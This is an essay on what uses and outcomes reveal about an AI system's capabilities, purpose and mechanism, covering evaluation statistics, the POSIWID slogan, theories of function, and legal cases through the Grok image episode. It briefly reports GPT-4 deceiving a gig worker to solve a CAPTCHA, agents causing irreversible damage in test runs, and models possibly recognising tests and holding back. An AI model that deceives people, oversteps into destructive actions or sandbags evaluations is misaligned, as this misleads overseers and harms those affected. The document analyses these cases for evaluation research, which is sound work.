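# What the uses of an AI system reveal about it, and what only an account of its workings can show

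## Three questions about a system and the evidence that bears on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that have learned from data to do things such as recognise faces, write text or imitate voices. Few people see how one works inside. Most people judge a system by what happens when somebody uses it, which they learn from a news story, a complaint or a bank statement. Regulators and researchers often have little more to go on. Whether such a judgement is sound depends on what it claims about the system, and on how probable the same events would have been if the claim were false.

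*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a case from Kolkata in which a 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller told him that a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. Within an hour the man had sent 95,990 rupees. He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports another, crueller use of voice cloning.

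Such a call is good evidence of what a system can do, but poor evidence of what its makers meant it to do or how it works. These are separate questions, but people who hear of the call tend to answer all three at once. They conclude that the software can copy a voice well enough to fool someone who knows the speaker, that its makers built it for deception, and that it must have learned how Ajoy talks, much as a human mimic would.

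### Capability, propensity, function, mechanism

A *capability* is something a system can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has made it do so. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), gives a stricter definition: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper puts "tried" in quotation marks because it does not assume that a model is an agent. Testing such a claim requires choosing tasks and a standard of success, and the choice can be wrong. For example, a man's success at spotting forged Yuan dynasty vases shows that he can spot forged Ming vases only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

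A *propensity* is what a system tends to do under given conditions, while a capability is what it can do. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat both as dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. They write a disposition as a function, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. To measure it, a researcher holds the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability changes. The features that matter for a capability are the demands of the task, while those that matter for a propensity are incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether anyone seems to be watching. For a voice-copying program, capability includes how short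 and noisy a recording can be before the program fails to produce a convincing copy, and propensity includes whether it refuses a user who plainly intends fraud.

The *intended function* of a system is what the people who made or deployed it meant it to do. It is a fact about those people, so two identical programs could have different intended functions. The *mechanism* consists of the parts and steps inside the system that produce its behaviour.

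Outside evidence is anything one can learn about a system without looking inside it, such as its uses, its results, its answers to tests and complaints about it. Inside evidence comes from its code, training data, internal activity or weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its output. Voudouris and colleagues argue that identifying a system's dispositions does not require inside evidence. Without knowing why a language model fails at mathematics, an experimenter can find the level of difficulty at which it starts to fail. If they are right, the demand to "open the black box" is sometimes misplaced, because well-designed outside tests may be enough to answer a question about capability.

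All of these terms presuppose a *system boundary*, which determines what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin draw it narrowly, defining a language model as only the mathematical function that takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat the procedure that picks a fragment, the filters and the hidden instructions that a company adds as background conditions. Voudouris and colleagues think no single boundary is correct, and they accept different choices so long as the tester states them. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, though the glass and box together may not be. Likewise, a model that could write harmful text may be part of a product that never shows any. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask testers to record the version of the model and the circumstances of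 the test, including its tools, settings and limits on computing.

A call like the one in Kolkata needs a model that generates speech, a product that gives strangers access to it, a fraudster who finds a recording and makes up the hospital story, and payment systems that let the money through. The loss is evidence about all of these together, but it does not show which contributed most. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, find the same difficulty in ordinary office use, where differences in how people phrase requests and act on the answers mix with the randomness of the model's output. They compare incident reports to medical case reports, which record what happened in one setting.

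The verdict on what a system can do can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malware while inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accordingly separates what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish from whether the model behaves as its developers and users intended. The two questions were mixed in 2023, when evaluators at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) reports the objection of a critic, Mitchell, that the testers had prompted the model vigorously and guided it closely. On that account, GPT-4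 and its testers carried out the deception together.

### How far one report should move a belief

Probability theory gives a way to state how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis H is true with the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4. When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

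odds after E = odds before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a market holds 1,000 voice programs, half of which can copy a voice well enough to fool an acquaintance. Makers built ten of the 1,000 for fraud and the rest for uses such as dubbing films and reading books aloud. Over a year, the police name 101 of the programs in reports of cloned-voice scams.

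| Programs (invented numbers) | Total | Named in a scam report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can copy a voice convincingly | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Cannot | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Built for fraud | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Built for something else | 990 | 99 | 10% |

The one report that names a program unable to copy a voice convincingly is a mistake, perhaps because the police named the wrong software. Suppose we pick a program at random and learn that a report names it. Reports name 20% of the programs that can copy a voice convincingly and 0.2% of those that cannot, a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds that this program can do it therefore rise from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of 99%. Reports also name 20% of the programs built for fraud and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds that this program's makers built it for fraud therefore rise from 1:99 to 2:99, which raises the probability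 from 1% to about 2%.

The same report settles one question but is weak evidence about the system's purpose, because fraudsters use whatever works, and most of what works has an honest purpose. A feature that no dubbing studio would want, such as a library of ready-made ransom demands, would have a far higher ratio on the question of purpose. The next section discusses whether results can show purpose at all. The report is even weaker evidence about mechanism. If two programs produce the same sound by different internal steps, the scam is equally probable with either, so the ratio between them is 1.

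Some researchers have gone further and proposed that behaviour should count for nothing in judgements about a machine's cognitive abilities unless there is a theoretical reason to expect those abilities, such as a link between its words and things in the world. They argue that people see minds everywhere and need a rule to restrain them. Rushing expressed this rule in probabilities and found that it absurdly implies that failing a behavioural test would be evidence that the system has the theoretically relevant feature. He proposes dropping the rule and letting behaviour revise one's causal picture of the system. The worry behind the rule is better addressed by asking how probable the behaviour would be from a system without the ability, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

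### What a success proves and a failure does not

If a system has done something, it can do at least that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this demonstrated minimum a *lower bound*. It applies to the system as tested, with the help it had then. A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only when its probability of success stays at least a set margin above zero. Most of the protection against flukes comes from repetition. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a procedure for producing and confirming a harmful output gives a false positive with probability ε, one reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε in favour of the capability, or 100 when ε is 1%.

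Failures don't show that a system lacks an ability, because a different attempt might have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a test in which the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original result had therefore understated what the model could do on this test by a factor of twenty.

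Some behaviour is also intermittent. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, many times on the same 20 tasks. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks and the most capable on one. The damage on that one task was irreversible, and a single audit run missed it 84% of the time. If runs are independent, the chance of missing it twice in a row is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, and it takes 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

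The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let p be the unknown probability of an event on each trial. The probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate may still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day could go wrong ten thousand times a day. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had begun to boast of operations without complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also considers how thoroughly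 anyone looked for problems, which the formula leaves out.

With AI, both the count of trials and the search for failures are doubtful. Test writers usually produce prompts from a modest number of templates. Answers to prompts from the same template, or family, resemble one another, so 300 prompts carry less information than 300 independent trials. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. As a rough guide, 300 prompts then count as 88, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes of a model as one trial when the expert adapts each attempt to the last answer.

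The prompts may also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from ordinary chatbot use and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so it is unknown how closely the test prompts resemble those.

How much a failed attempt shows depends on how often the same attempt would succeed against a model that has the ability. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign of attacks elicits harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only one and a half. To learn the success rate against dangerous models, testers need to run the campaign on a model that certainly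 has the ability, which is called a *positive control*. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the result. Even a good control would be misleading if a model recognised the test and held back.

### When testers may conclude that an ability is absent

Several works from 2026 examine what can be concluded from a clean record. In Kaur's analysis, the answer depends on how common the harm would be. Suppose a test of 520 prompts yields no harmful answers, and we compare two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. A single harmful answer would still have cut them by a factor of about seven, because the worse hypothesis predicts about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is close to no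 evidence. On this analysis, existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, start from the policy instead. A regulator names a threshold, and the tester asks whether the data justify claiming that the model's success rate is below it. Their sequential version, which checks results as they come in, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They applied the method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited conclusions of "no capability" rested on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policies implied. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, address the wider question of when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them.

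Barnett and Thiergart had argued that tests of behaviour cannot set any upper bound on capability. This conflicts less with the later work than it seems to, because a statistical test bounds the success rate only under the procedure the tester used. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% may have been a good estimate of that rate, and ten thousand more trials with the old scaffolding would have made it more precise but no closer to 71%. So a claim that a capability is absent can be sound for a stated procedure, or for attackers whose methods are no better than the tester's, but it does not extend to methods developed later.

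Voudouris and colleagues hope to learn more by treating capabilities as dispositions. When a test would be too dangerous, they propose to vary the difficulty of harmless tasks with a similar structure, plot how success declines as difficulty rises, and extrapolate the curve, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They concede that no mature theory yet identifies the features that make a task hard for a language model. Without such a theory, the extrapolation assumes that the harmless and dangerous tasks are hard for the same reasons. That is at least partly an assumption about the model's internal workings, so evidence about those workings might help.

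### Cases without a total

Reports of harm are also hard to interpret because nobody designed them as a test. Turning a number of cases into a rate requires a *denominator*, the number of occasions on which the outcome could have occurred. According to Seth, India recorded 2.8 million complaints of cyber-fraud in 2025, with losses of about 225 billion rupees, but the government has no separate figure for voice cloning. Even with a precise count of cloned-voice scams, one would need to know how many such calls fraudsters made to work out their success rate. Drug regulators have long known about this problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance tells companies not to calculate how often a side effect occurs from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in.

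The reports that do arrive are not a random sample either. They are subject to a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be noticed or reported. The man in Kolkata discovered the fraud because he contacted the real Ajoy. Someone who hangs up on a clumsy imitation may never tell the police, and a victim who never checks won't know there is anything to report. An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries, where the zero is informative if 99% of the residents have answered but tells us very little if 10% have. Selection can badly distort an estimate of how often something happens, but it doesn't weaken a lower bound, which one genuine case is enough to establish however it came to light.

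Even a complete count includes frauds that would have succeeded anyway, since criminals could pose as relatives over a bad phone line before voice cloning existed. The *marginal effect* of a system is the difference it makes compared with what people would have done without it. If cloned voices succeed in six calls out of a hundred and ordinary impersonation by the same criminals succeeds in five, the software has added one success per hundred calls, though it played a part in all six. To measure this effect, researchers must treat the system's help like the drug in a trial and compare people who have it with similar people who do not. The result depends partly on the people. Voudouris and colleagues note that when a group attempts a hack with AI assistance, its skill, size and motivation may matter more than the model. A comparison that finds no significant difference does not show that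 the system is harmless, since the study may have been too small to detect one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size.

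## Does what a system does show what it is for?

According to a well-known slogan, results do reveal purpose, because "the purpose of a system is what it does" (often shortened to POSIWID). Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, used it in his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and in many later talks. If the slogan is true without qualification, a voice-copying program that fraudsters use is a fraud tool, whatever its makers intended. A report of a scam would then be strong evidence of the program's purpose, whereas in the invented market of voice programs it was weak evidence.

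### What Beer wanted the rule for

Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, and wanted to know what an organisation needs to survive. He recalls in *Viable System Model* that he first gave his answer in set theory, which people found hard to follow, and then in the vocabulary of the nervous system, which offended some commentators. He rebuilt it from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise*. The book's central idea is that every viable system contains a smaller viable system and sits within a larger one, as a department sits within a company.

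A consultant who maps such an organisation needs to know what each part produces, but managers tend to describe what they hope it produces. In a 2001 address in Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer said that his dictum "stands for bald fact" and was a better place to start than good intentions or moral judgement. An article in Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

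Beer accepted that different observers would impute, or assign, different purposes to the same system. A car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults before it was repaired. The company may have wanted to keep little money tied up in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, this was a system for not supplying spare parts. By the same reasoning, he concluded that the railway network existed to discourage him from travelling by train, because the nearest mainline station was forty miles from his home. He admitted that such conclusions might be absurd. They describe how a system affects one person, which may have little to do with what its designers wanted.

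### How critics of AI apply it

Later writers have often turned the rule into a claim about design. In the most sweeping version, *Systems*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2024) advises readers to assume that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". When American jails hold innocent people in deadly conditions because they can't afford bail, he writes, "this is the system working correctly". Dash is writing about institutions. He begins with a working assumption, but by the end of the essay he calls it an "obvious truth".

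In *On Being an Outlier*, Williams applies the rule to AI in medicine and welfare. Developers tend to describe harm to disabled people as an accident that better data will fix. Williams replies that intent is irrelevant, and that what a system does "automatically becomes its purpose if that system is allowed to continue". On this view, the purpose of algorithms in medical care, benefits decisions and public health "is to accelerate disabled death".

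The essay describes Carrie Ann Lucas, a disability activist who died in 2019 after an insurer refused to pay for the antibiotic her doctor had ordered, and Michael Hickson, a disabled man from whom a Texas hospital withheld treatment in 2020. Williams names no algorithm in either case, but argues that models which learn from a history of such decisions will repeat them. That claim about mechanism may well be right, but the two deaths are evidence about an insurer and a hospital, not about how a model works.

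A third critic discusses Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and lecture notes, and offered it as a help to researchers who had too much to read. *The Purpose of a System is What it Does*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, sets that aim aside and lists what the public demonstration did. Given a short prompt on any topic, it quickly produced a convincing but inaccurate paper, which the user could pass on with no sign that a machine had written it. The critic concludes that "Galactica is a misinformation engine".

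Meta closed the demonstration after three days. Under Williams's rule, misinformation never became Galactica's purpose, because nobody allowed the system to continue. Under the newsletter's rule, it became the purpose within those three days. The newsletter's list also shows what the system could produce for a user who wanted false papers. Meta's head of AI complained that nobody had documented any harm, and the newsletter answers that critics should point out possible harms before they happen. The possibility of harm is a good reason to withdraw a model, but it doesn't depend on what the model was for.

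### The cancer hospital and the buses

In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". If it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital cures two-thirds because cancer is hard to cure, the army is in a stalemate because Russia also wants to win, and the buses emit carbon dioxide as a by-product of carrying people.

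Some systems thinkers would object to the word "by-product". Meadows, a systems scientist, quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, for whom "side-effects" means roughly "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". Diesel buses emit carbon dioxide as reliably as they carry passengers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander answers a similar objection by imagining a city department set up to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its pipes. The department and the bus system both emit gas and move people, yet we would want to say that they have different purposes. Offering each a free clean engine would show which was which, because the bus system would accept it and the department would not.

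Alexander proposes a similar test for the hospital. The hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy policy that cured more patients. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody there would agree to a plan to bring it back down to two-thirds. We can therefore predict what the staff will do by assuming they aim to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming they aim to cure two-thirds.

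The same test counts against Beer's corollary that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. In Alexander's example, Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration of the country's nuclear programme. But someone who assumes it is trying to stop the infiltration will still correctly expect it to question staff and intercept messages.

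These tests use outside evidence, but a single result is not enough. They examine what a system would do if circumstances changed, which is also how Voudouris and colleagues would measure a propensity. Donella Meadows also asks for more than a single result in the best-known defence of reading purposes from behaviour, *Thinking in Systems* (2008), where she advises an observer to "watch for a while". In her example, a frog catches one fly by turning right, another by turning left and a third by turning round. Every turn ends with a fly, so the observer concludes that the frog's purpose has to do with flies.

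Her other example is a government that proclaims its interest in the environment but devotes little money or effort to it. Meadows concludes that protecting the environment is not the government's purpose. She bases this on what the government spends and doesn't mention how polluted the rivers are. A government that spent heavily and still had dirty rivers would be like the hospital, so Alexander's examples don't refute her version of the rule.

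However, a system's "purpose" in Meadows's sense need not be what anyone in the system intends. In her example, people seeking relief from pain, dealers seeking money and governments banning drugs together produce a society with widespread addiction and crime, which none of them wants. Alexander accepts that this use of "purpose" makes sense for systems that nobody designed. Used this way, the word does not describe a system's intended function.

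### Incentives, and failures that people tolerate

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Aashish Reddy argues that the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" works where incentives cause the bad result, but fails where the task is simply hard. If a civil service describes its goal as rapid innovation but rewards caution, caution is a better guide to its purpose. Reddy adds that only people have goals, whereas systems have purposes. An institution's founders, present leaders and staff may all want different things, so it is unclear whose goal would count as the institution's own.

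Alexander sees no need for the distinction, because everyone will understand someone who says that the goal is rapid change and that perverse incentives prevent it. The more serious difficulty for Reddy is a practical one, that an observer must already have studied how the organisation works to know whether incentives or hard problems produced a result. Reddy offers the rule as a shortcut for people who cannot do that, and he concedes that for the hospital and the army one would have to analyse the structure directly.

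Many readers told Alexander that the slogan meant only that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether some other purpose matters more. He agreed with this but objected to stating it as a universal law. One reader, Rob, explained that a consultant like Beer would have needed the idea because his clients could otherwise defend a failing system indefinitely by repeating what it was supposed to achieve. In Rob's view, someone who knows the results and carries on has tacitly accepted them.

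How much a tolerated failure reveals depends on how hard it would have been to stop. Suppose a company learns that fraudsters use its product and has done nothing about it six months later. One hypothesis is that the company accepts the fraud, and another is that it would stop the fraud if it reasonably could. The percentages below are invented.

| Cost of stopping the fraud | Companies that accept the fraud and do nothing | Companies that object to it and do nothing | Likelihood ratio |
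|---|---|---|---|
| A small software change | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Loss of the product for honest users too | 95% | 75% | about 1.3 |

Six months of inaction are strong evidence that the company accepts the fraud if the remedy is cheap, but weak evidence if the remedy would ruin the product, since most companies would hesitate to use it. In some systems, every setting has a drawback. British police forces, for instance, must choose how close a match their face-search software requires. A stricter threshold means fewer wrong matches but more missed suspects, so the wrong matches that remain don't show that the police want them.

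Accepting a result is also different from aiming at it. Another of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, borrowed a test from Catholic ethics: would the system gladly give up the bad effect if it could keep the good one? Alexander liked the test but pointed out that people within a system may answer differently. A charity's donors and junior staff might gladly help the poor without paying the chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive might not. The purpose one infers from results also depends on what one counts as part of the system. For example, a housing office may make homes slightly cheaper while planning laws, neighbours and investors make them much more expensive.

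Both problems are smaller if the claim is about particular people. If they know of a result and could prevent it without giving up much, but don't, their inaction is evidence that they accept it. This part of Beer's rule still holds after the debate. Showing that they want the result takes more evidence, such as signs that they act to restore it when something else reduces it.

### Two accounts of function

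Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar question, because organs have functions although nobody designed them. Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) proposes a definition that covers both organs and tools. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is the function. The explanation for why a tool is there usually involves the people who made, bought or kept it.

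Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample to Wright's definition. A scientist notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break remains because it releases gas, so on Wright's definition releasing gas is its function, though nobody wanted or accepted the break. A harmful result can likewise persist by disabling whoever would have stopped it, so a failure that persists has not necessarily been tolerated.

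Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the larger system that a researcher has chosen to explain. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the body delivers oxygen, while its sound has a function in an explanation of how doctors diagnose disease with a stethoscope. Critics found this too permissive, since almost any part of anything contributes to something. Cummins replied that such an analysis has explanatory value only when the parts do simpler and different things from the whole.

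The two accounts differ on the function of a general-purpose AI model used by a criminal gang. Cummins would ask how the gang takes money from strangers. The model contributes by producing a voice or a letter that the victim trusts, so on his account its function within the gang is to deceive people, whatever the developer wanted.

On Wright's account, the model's function depends on why it is there. If the developer built it and keeps selling it because customers pay for dubbing, drafting and programming, deceiving people is not its function, since fraud doesn't explain why it was built or why it is still sold. That would change if fraudsters came to provide so much of the revenue that the company kept selling the model because of them. A single copy may also have a different function from the product as a whole, since the copy on a fraudster's computer is there because it deceives people.

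People who use Beer's slogan against AI companies often start by identifying the part a model plays in some harm, which is a function in Cummins's sense. They then blame the company as though they had shown that the harm is why the model exists, which would be a function in Wright's sense. To support that second claim, they need evidence about why the company made the model or why it keeps offering it.

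### What the law accepts as evidence of purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly has to make this inference. It approves drugs and medical devices for particular uses, but doctors may lawfully prescribe them for others. A manufacturer that intends an unapproved use can be breaking the law, so the FDA needs to determine what manufacturers intend. Its rule used to require a firm that knew of another use to provide labelling for it. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), this seemed to make firms responsible for unapproved uses merely because they knew of them. In 2015, the FDA proposed removing the requirement, and it issued its final rule in August 2021.

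The current US regulation on devices, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), says the FDA will not regard a firm as intending a new use of an approved device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that doctors use it that way. Because of the word "solely", the agency may still weigh such knowledge together with other evidence, as Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's commentary, stresses. Manufacturers had asked the FDA to consider only their promotional claims, but it refused, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*. The agency may also consider a product's design or composition and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. Finding evidence of design often requires examining the inside of the product, as researchers did when they took apart the code of a police app used in Xinjiang.

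The rule makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Any competent manufacturer follows how doctors use its products, so a firm that wants an unapproved use and a firm that doesn't are about equally likely to know of it. As evidence that the firm wants the use, knowledge alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio would be much higher for sales visits to specialists who could use the drug only in the unapproved way.

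American courts have had a longer version of this argument in copyright cases, in deciding when a product's maker is liable for customers who use it to copy illegally. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces it back to 1911, when the Supreme Court held a film company liable for unauthorised showings of *Ben Hur*. The company had advertised its film for that use, and the Court contrasted it with a liquor seller who merely knows that a buyer intends to do something unlawful.

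In Sony v. Universal (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder. Representatives of the four major American sports leagues testified that they didn't mind viewers recording their broadcasts, and the children's presenter Fred Rogers was glad that families could record his programme and watch it together. By five votes to four, the Court held that a manufacturer is not liable if its product is capable of substantial lawful uses. Because the test is what the product can be used for, a court doesn't have to count how many owners copied films illegally.

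MGM v. Grokster (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films without permission, though it also had lawful uses. A lower court had applied the Betamax rule and found for the software companies. The Supreme Court reversed because there was evidence of intent beyond the software's design and use. As Ochoa recounts, the companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that the courts had effectively shut down. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising income rose with use of the software. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

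Cox v. Sony, which the Court decided in March 2026, is close to a pure case of tolerated failure. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a firm working for the record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each identifying a subscriber whose connection had been used to share music illegally. Cox had about six million subscribers, so the notices concerned fewer than 3% of them, even if each identified a different one. In that period Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars. The appeals court upheld the finding that Cox was liable for its customers' infringement, reasoning that Cox, to avoid losing revenue, had kept serving customers it expected to infringe again.

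The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had no good reason to exclude other routes to liability, such as aiding and abetting, but agreed that the plaintiffs had not proved the necessary intent.

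The contrast between the 32 subscribers and the hundreds of thousands is still evidence that Cox accepted a good deal of infringement, since it disconnected people readily when its own income was at stake. But Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. It also could not tell which person behind a connection had broken the law, so a disconnection might have punished a whole household or coffee shop. Even if Cox did accept the infringement, that was not enough for the record companies to win, because the Court required proof of something stronger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the decision is likely to protect AI companies as well, when they make tools that some customers use to infringe.

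The European Union's AI Act (2024) distinguishes a system's intended use from its predictable misuse. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. This is nearly the opposite of Beer's rule, and alone it would let a company avoid responsibility by describing its product carefully. The act therefore adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of systems that the act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of both. To rely on foreseeable misuse, a regulator has to show that the misuse was predictable, but not that the company wanted it. The act's ban on manipulative systems goes further by including results directly. It covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting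 people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

### The images made with Grok

A case from early 2026 shows how differently these rules can treat the same events. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X, where users can address Grok in their posts. Around the turn of the year, many users asked it to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, which showed that it could make such images.

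The Betamax rule would imply that Grok was not made for abuse, because a chatbot that answers questions and draws pictures has many lawful uses. The rule is less favorable to xAI if it is applied to a single feature instead of the whole chatbot. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January 2026, he singled out the "spicy mode" of xAI's image generator, which produces explicit content and had been used by the company as a selling point. Such marketing resembles the evidence in Grokster. But customers can also use an explicit mode to draw imaginary people, so the marketing is better evidence that xAI wanted sexual images than that it wanted sexual images of real people without their consent.

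Bonta also cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok had generated between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. Unlike most reports of misuse, this one gives a proportion, which makes it hard to describe sexualised images as a rare accident. It doesn't show how many of the people were real or had agreed, and a high share can reflect what users asked for as well as what the company hoped they would ask for.

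The company's response is better evidence of what it was willing to accept. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in public replies. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service, although payment details also make offenders easier to trace. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. However well these worked, the company introduced them within about two weeks of the surge, so it is hard to argue that technical obstacles explain why they were missing before. Each day that the company knew of the images and left the feature unchanged adds to the evidence that it accepted them. Its later decision to restrict the feature, made under pressure from several governments, is some evidence against the idea that it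 wanted the images.

Under the FDA's approach, the marketing, the design of the feature and what the company knew could all count together as evidence. Under Cox, the company's knowledge and slowness to act would not be enough unless it also encouraged the use or its service had no other substantial use. But Cox is a copyright decision and doesn't govern laws on intimate images.

On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service. It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The misuse was plainly foreseeable, because "undressing" apps had been in the news for years, but the AI Act's duty to plan for such misuse applies to high-risk systems. That category covers uses such as recruitment and policing and does not include ordinary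 image generators.

The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation of X on 12 January, under the Online Safety Act. Among other things, it asked whether X had assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal images, and whether it had taken appropriate steps to prevent this. Neither regulator needed to establish what Grok was for, but both needed to know what counted as part of the system they were investigating. In Ofcom's case, the law determined this. Ofcom explained that the act does not cover every kind of chatbot and that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app made images. It could therefore examine how X handled an image that Grok had posted on X, but not how the app had produced the same image for a user in private.

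## Lessons from complex systems: a microchip studied like a brain, and smoking and lung cancer

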